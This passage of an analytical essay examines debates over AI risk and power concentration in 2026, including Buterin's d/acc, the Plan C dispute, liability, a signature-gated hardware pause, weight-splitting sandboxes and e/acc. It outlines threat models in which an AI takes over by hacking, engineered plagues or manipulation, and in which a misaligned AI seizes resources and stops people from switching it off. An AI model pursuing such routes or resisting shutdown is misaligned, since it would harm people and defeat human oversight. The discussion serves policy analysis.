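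They also proposed a way to pay the people whose writing trains AI. Developers already decide how much of each kind of data to use, which indicates how to divide the money. They also measure how much a model improves with more data, which indicates how much money there should be. Organizations like those that collect royalties for musicians could then distribute it. The evidence does not fully support this method, because the proportions in a training mixture reflect what a developer needs from each source, not what any one author's work contributed.

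Reverse alignment would require less of AI companies than Buterin's taxes would. Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research, Evans is a professor and a researcher at Google, and they stated that they did not want to temper enthusiasm for AI. Their connections may help the coalition get its ideas adopted, but they are also a reason to note that it does not propose breaking up the largest developers. According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, a persistent minority of members at a discussion in August preferred to organize political power without relying on AI at all.

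Fauler, von Rosenstiel and colleagues (2026) address concentration more directly in *The Plural Stack*, a proposal for Europe. They reject the common idea that Europe needs its own technology giants, because a European giant would have the same incentives to lock in its users. They credit the European Union's Digital Markets Act with restraining dominant platforms but argue that such regulation does not create anything to replace them.

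As a replacement, Fauler and colleagues propose open protocols, which are public rules that let different companies' products work together. Email is the standard example. Anyone can run an email service and exchange messages with users of every other service, whereas Apple decides who may connect to iMessage. Fauler and colleagues want governments to fund open protocols, buy products that use them and require interoperability, and they want decisions made as close as possible to the communities affected.

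Email also shows a limit of the plan, which is that an open protocol does not stop a market from concentrating. Email's protocol has been open for decades, yet a few large companies run most people's mailboxes. Users still have some protection because they can leave those companies more easily than they could leave a closed network. An open protocol also would not supply the computing power needed to train a leading AI model.

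These proposals share many tools with d/acc, including Community Notes and zero-knowledge proofs, but differ in what they mainly try to prevent. Buterin asks whether a technology makes attack or protection easier, and would build vaccines and secure software even if institutions stayed as they are. RadicalxChange writers ask whether institutions can absorb the technology and whether the people affected have a say. *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) extends this concern to alignment itself, and would have citizens instead of corporations decide what "aligned" means. RadicalxChange writers also expect more from governments, while Buterin prefers protections that work when the government is the threat.

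### The dispute over Plan C

Required diffusion conflicts with a common AI safety strategy, keeping the most careful developers ahead. The conflict became public in November 2026, after Alexander published *Against SURA*. Alexander used SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to mean the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop advancing AI even if their rivals continue, and that safety-minded employees should resign.

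Mowshowitz (2026) summarized Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, but he thinks it will probably not happen. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on the fallback, Plan C. Safety-minded companies would build up a lead, pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task), and use the lead to work on alignment. They would release the result just before less careful rivals caught up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use.

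The economist's version of this argument challenges diffusion most directly. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argued that monitoring and delay are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. On this view, a tax that helps rivals catch up would make everyone less safe. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker wrote that the sponsor did not influence the views in it.

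Buterin replied on 28 November, basing his argument on Alexander's older essays. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argued that Plan C is a symmetric weapon. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they must therefore develop it first. American nationalists who want to beat China reason the same way, and so could every other competitor. He added that in many conflicts both sides have good grounds for thinking themselves right.

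He also doubted that the plan would work. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his warning that several companies might each adopt Plan C and then treat one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats. The pressure to stay ahead would push them to be secretive and to trust fewer and fewer others.

Buterin would instead spread defensive AI widely, so that no organization has a decisive advantage, and he sympathizes with developers of open-weight models. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. If three countries each held a third of a model's layers, every request would have to pass through all three, and any one of them could stop the model. The countries would need to verify that the developer had kept no complete copy, and they could still collude. The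 sandbox also wouldn't restrict a rival model trained elsewhere.

The sandbox makes a model hard for anyone to run alone, so it conflicts with open weights, which let everyone run it. Buterin sympathizes with open weights, but the sandbox fits a hypothetical that his essay treats separately, in which he is more convinced that superintelligence is near and open weights are dangerous.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. He repeated that he would prefer a pause that includes governments, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves. But he denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats despite their faults, would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and would not want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

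Pace answered with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to defeat the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

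In Alexander's comparisons, it matters a great deal who wins, while in Pace's the weapon may destroy everyone no matter who holds it. Whether resignations are worthwhile depends heavily on this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company leads and 40 percent if a careless one does, and that resignations cut the careful company's chance of leading from 60 to 40 percent. The overall risk then rises from 28 to 32 percent. If a global pause would reduce the risk to 5 percent, the resignations reduce the overall risk only if they make a pause at least 15 percentage points more likely. If the careful company's risk is instead 38 percent, the required increase is only slightly more than 1 point.

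Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its research on more powerful models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose only part of its lead. Irving also disputed that companies would find it easier to promise a pause conditional on others joining, because they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

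A conditional pause might settle part of the argument about catastrophe, but it would not answer Buterin's objection about power. If Plan C succeeded, a few companies and the governments with authority over them would control an obedient superintelligence and decide who benefits. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his complaint that existing plans to share the wealth could mainly serve citizens of the developer's country, and that most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to any of it.

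## Objections from AI risk, and the replies

Buterin's case against Plan C depends on having a better alternative to offer while AI advances quickly. In an 80,000 Hours interview with him, the host said the 2023 essay might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and a well-known account warning of extinction from AI had ever shared approvingly. It could please both camps partly because it said little about what to do if superintelligence was only a few years away.

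### Short timelines

In *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his programme came from people working on AI safety. They agreed that better vaccines and secure software would be worth building if there were half a century to build them. But they expected AI to match people in about three years and become superintelligent about three years after that, so they thought governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals for slowing it down, and made two proposals.

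One of Buterin's suggestions was legal liability, which lets people sue over harm they suffer. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Liability would encourage them to buy tools that keep responding to a person, which he called "mecha suits for the human mind", instead of systems that act by themselves. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop a model or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion was to make owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines to make a virus, the laboratory would owe damages, so it would have a reason to secure the machines beforehand.

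He thought liability would stay effective longer than rules aimed at today's models. California's proposed AI safety law, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but developers were already shifting their spending from training models to running them.

Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million. Lawsuits also would not restrain armies, which Buterin considered the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

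If liability proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, which would stop working unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signatories could not let a favoured company or army continue while everyone else stopped. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

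Buterin guessed that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But better software might soon offset the pause. If researchers found ways each year to get the same result with a sixth of the computing power, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in about 1.3 years and a 99 percent cut in about 2.6. Their progress would probably be slower, since they need computers for their experiments.

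The plan would also be slow to take effect, because only new hardware would contain the chip and replacing the machines already in data centres takes years. If superintelligence is three years away, governments would have to require the chip almost at once or find another way to switch off the older machines.

The signatories would hold the kind of central power d/acc is meant to avoid. Their power would be narrow, since they could stop all the hardware but could not direct it or choose who may use it. Still, any one of the three could threaten to halt the world's AI industry unless its demands were met. A signatory could also cause a shutdown by accident. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both dangers, but two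 signatories could then keep the hardware running over the third's objection.

Buterin himself called liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He thought a laptop would probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the world would have to use the extra time to build defences. In November 2026 he was still uncertain, claiming only "medium confidence" in his own arguments, and he described one school of thought that expects AI capable of destroying the world in under three years.

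### Whether defence can keep up

A longer delay helps only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, argued for optimism in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). Centuries of new weapons have produced no lasting trend in the share of people killed in wars, and computer crime has not overwhelmed the internet despite enormous growth in the number of machines to attack. Both sides generally get the new technology, and each adapts to the other.

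Death rates are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance, though, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, yet no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Buterin counts them as a technology that favours attack. A long-run average is also little help in estimating the risk of a rare event that could end the series.

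Buterin replies to the pessimists that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal. *d/acc* lists three ways an AI might take over (hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people) and matches each with a type of defence. The protection this gives depends on whether the AI needs all three methods or only one. Suppose each defence works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the AI must succeed at all three, it fails 99.9 percent of the time, but if any one is enough, it fails only 73 percent of the time. A takeover might well need several successes, because an AI that killed everyone with a virus would still need machines to keep the power stations running. An AI or a terrorist group that only wanted to kill people might need just one.

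Buterin applied his view to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In a reply that Kokotajlo (2025) shared on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI astonishing new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the planet with factories by 2030, the second strongest could at least fill buildings with air filters and virus detectors. This criticism is fair, but it assumes that the second strongest AI is on humanity's side and that people let it do the work in time.

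Defensive work can also backfire. Research on how viruses might become more dangerous can help vaccine makers, but the results could also guide an attacker, and the samples could escape. Similarly, a program that finds software flaws so that owners can fix them will also find those flaws for attackers.

Cryptocurrency's record is somewhat encouraging for defenders. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin accepted that computer security is generally poor, but pointed out that anyone who could break into people's wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, and that most of this money had stayed safe for over a decade. He also saw progress in phones with separate security chips and in browsers that keep web applications away from a user's files. However, he was writing in 2023, and defences that stopped human thieves may fail against AI that searches for flaws much faster.

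Buterin hopes that AI will eventually remove most software flaws before anyone can exploit them. His main method is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such proofs used to take experts so long to write that few programs had them. In *d/acc*, he listed formal verification among the technologies that were improving enough to make much better cybersecurity possible.

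However, a proof covers only what the specification mentions. It does not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. It also does not protect encryption if someone finds a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problem, and nobody has proved that this is impossible for most encryption methods. Defenders may well have the advantage once most software is verified, but until then AI may find flaws faster than people can repair them.

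### If anyone can cause a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even a good defence may fail if enough people are able to attack. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He argued that civilization could survive in such a world only with far stronger policing and global government than exist today.

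The danger rises quickly as power spreads. Suppose each person with a catastrophic weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If a hundred people have one, the yearly risk of an attack is 0.01 percent. If ten million people do, an attack is almost certain. A defence that stopped 99 percent of attacks would still leave a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent that one would succeed, and it would have to stop 99.99 percent to cut that risk to about 0.1 percent.

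Biology comes closest to Bostrom's example. Buterin noted in *My techno-optimism* that a person could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. It can also be impossible to tell who released a virus, so the threat of retaliation deters less than it does with missiles.

Buterin answers in *Balance of power* that defensive technology should spread along with other technologies. If everyone has clean air, rapid vaccines and secure computers, fewer people can cause a catastrophe, and governments have less of an excuse to take control out of fear. In *d/acc* he quotes Bostrom's alternative, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to interpret, and replies that the central authority is often a danger itself.

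Buterin's answer works for threats that people can defend against. Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies for which no adequate defence exists, and nobody can know in advance that none will be invented. The two men are therefore weighing different disasters. Coinlive reports that Buterin, in a 2026 debate, named the spread of dangerous AI as one of his two main fears but said that the other, permanent and inescapable dictatorship, is the one that keeps him awake. Someone who thinks an indefensible technology is likely could share both fears and still accept more surveillance than Buterin would.

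His expectation about laptops makes the problem harder, because a rule that covers only data centres will stop working if a laptop can eventually run what only a supercomputer runs today. Buterin wrote in 2023 that without a world government able to find every small group with a few processors, somebody would eventually build a superintelligent AI.

### A balance among AIs

Many opponents of central control would answer that no single AI needs to be trustworthy if there are many. Buterin called this "polytheistic AI" in *My techno-optimism* and doubted that it would last. His doubt came from Ethereum, where thousands of computers keep a shared record by running any of several compatible programs. If most ran the same program, a single mistake in it could disrupt the whole network. One program, Prysm, once had a share above 70 percent, until the community campaigned for alternatives and brought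 it below 45 percent.

Buterin concluded that a balance is possible but needs constant, deliberate effort. The conditions were also much easier than they would be with AI. People who ran Prysm could easily switch to another program, and they all wanted the network to survive, whereas the developer of a leading AI would be giving up profit and power.

The balance is especially fragile if AI speeds up its own improvement. Suppose one AI starts with an ability of 1.1 and another with 1. If both improve at a rate proportional to their ability, the leader always stays 10 percent ahead. But if the rate is proportional to the *square* of ability, *x*, then

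*dx*/*dt* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*)

where *x*₀ is the starting ability. At time 0.9 the follower has reached 10 and the leader 110, so a lead of 10 percent has become elevenfold. Real progress need not follow this curve. Shortages of chips or data could flatten it, and followers can copy the leader. Buterin's later call for required diffusion is an attempt to keep such copying possible, but he had argued in 2023 that once AIs are more powerful than people, no force could restore a lost balance.

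Buterin also disliked the outcome in which the balance holds. When he asked people for a fictional future with superintelligence they would want to live in, they most often named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people live in comfort while artificial Minds make the important decisions. He thought the people in these books were effectively pets. He argued that keeping humans formally in command would not help for long, and compared the situation to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release.

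His alternative was to bring people and machines closer together. Developers would begin with tools that let a person correct the work at every step, as an artist does when editing a picture with AI. Later, brain-computer interfaces would shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might run copies of their own minds on computers.

Buterin's own argument about competition counts against this plan. He wrote that civilizations that give humans a secondary role would outperform those that insist on human control. A person with a fast connection to a computer still thinks at the speed of a brain, so a system that waits for her may lose to one that does not. Safe brain implants also need years of medical trials, so the plan is poorly suited to a world where advanced AI arrives soon. It might preserve human influence if AI develops slowly, or if governments restrict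 systems that leave people out.

### Verdon's case against steering

Guillaume Verdon thinks d/acc restrains progress too much, whereas the critics discussed so far think it does too little to restrain AI. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* introduces him as a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, founded the hardware company Extropic and created e/acc under the name Beff Jezos.

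Verdon and Buterin debated for over an hour and a half in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The hosts may not have been neutral. Andreessen co-founded the investment firm behind the programme, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) appears beside another episode in which the moderator, Eddy Lazzarin, presents the case against an AI pause. Verdon also has a commercial interest, since Extropic designs computing hardware for AI.

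Supporters of e/acc use thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, to argue that progress should not be held back. They say nature favours arrangements of matter that capture and use energy well. They regard life as one such arrangement and civilization as a more effective one, and conclude that a society that restrains its growth will lose to one that does not. But physics allows a civilization to use its energy for vaccines or for weapons, and the argument gives no reason to expect the better choice.

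Buterin's historical examples are more useful here. In *My techno-optimism* he pointed out that London's air grew cleaner over the past century because people acted to clean it, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. These cases show that societies can steer a technology. However, the changes took decades and, unlike with AI, nobody expected continued pollution to bring a decisive military advantage.

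*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a secondhand account of the dispute, attributes to Verdon's side the more practical argument that fast, competitive progress spreads power better than any designed restraint, and that slowing down lets less scrupulous developers pull ahead. The article adds that decentralized organizations can take weeks to reach a decision and that rich participants can buy votes. Above all, training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make or afford.

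The shortage of chips is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to decentralize AI with software and voting rules. But it also weakens the claim that competition will spread power without help, and it makes Buterin's hardware pause more practical, since inspectors would only need to watch a few manufacturers.

Buterin made a concession to Verdon in return. According to Coinlive, he would rather see human-level AI arrive in eight years than in four, and would not accept a delay of four hundred years. Coinlive also reports that he questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path at all. His position therefore depends on institutions that could make that choice and keep to it.

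### What votes and grants could change

Voting and funding mechanisms could help most with supplying defences. Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that the leading projects in vaccines, medical hardware and most of his other chosen fields are proprietary, because openly shared work is hard to sell. Better public funding could pay for open versions and for software maintainers to repair the flaws that AI finds. The funding would have to be far larger than Gitcoin's, and someone would still have to exclude harmful projects, which quadratic funding does badly.

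Public deliberation could also give a pause more legitimacy. Citizens could help decide which bodies should sign the weekly approvals for the world's AI hardware, what warning signs would justify stopping it and when to restart it. They might use a process like Pol.is to find conditions that both supporters and opponents of a pause accept. But a few officials would still make the weekly decision, and an army with its own chip factory could ignore it.

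No voting rule addresses the problem of an AI that does not pursue the goals its makers intended. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument that superintelligent AI would very probably have the wrong goals and that building it with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Buterin had accepted part of this reasoning in 2023: almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less risk of interference, so an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to take what people need and to stop them from switching it off.

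Estimates of the danger vary widely. Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave an average chance of 5 to 10 percent that AI would kill everyone, while Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as putting the risk above 50 percent. Plurality and alignment research address different failures, and the difference matters even at the lower figure. If citizens decide what an AI should value, as Tang proposes, developers have a fairer goal, but they may still fail to build an AI that holds those values. If the public voted for a two-year pause, researchers would need to learn within those two years how to make an AI reliably pursue what the public had chosen.
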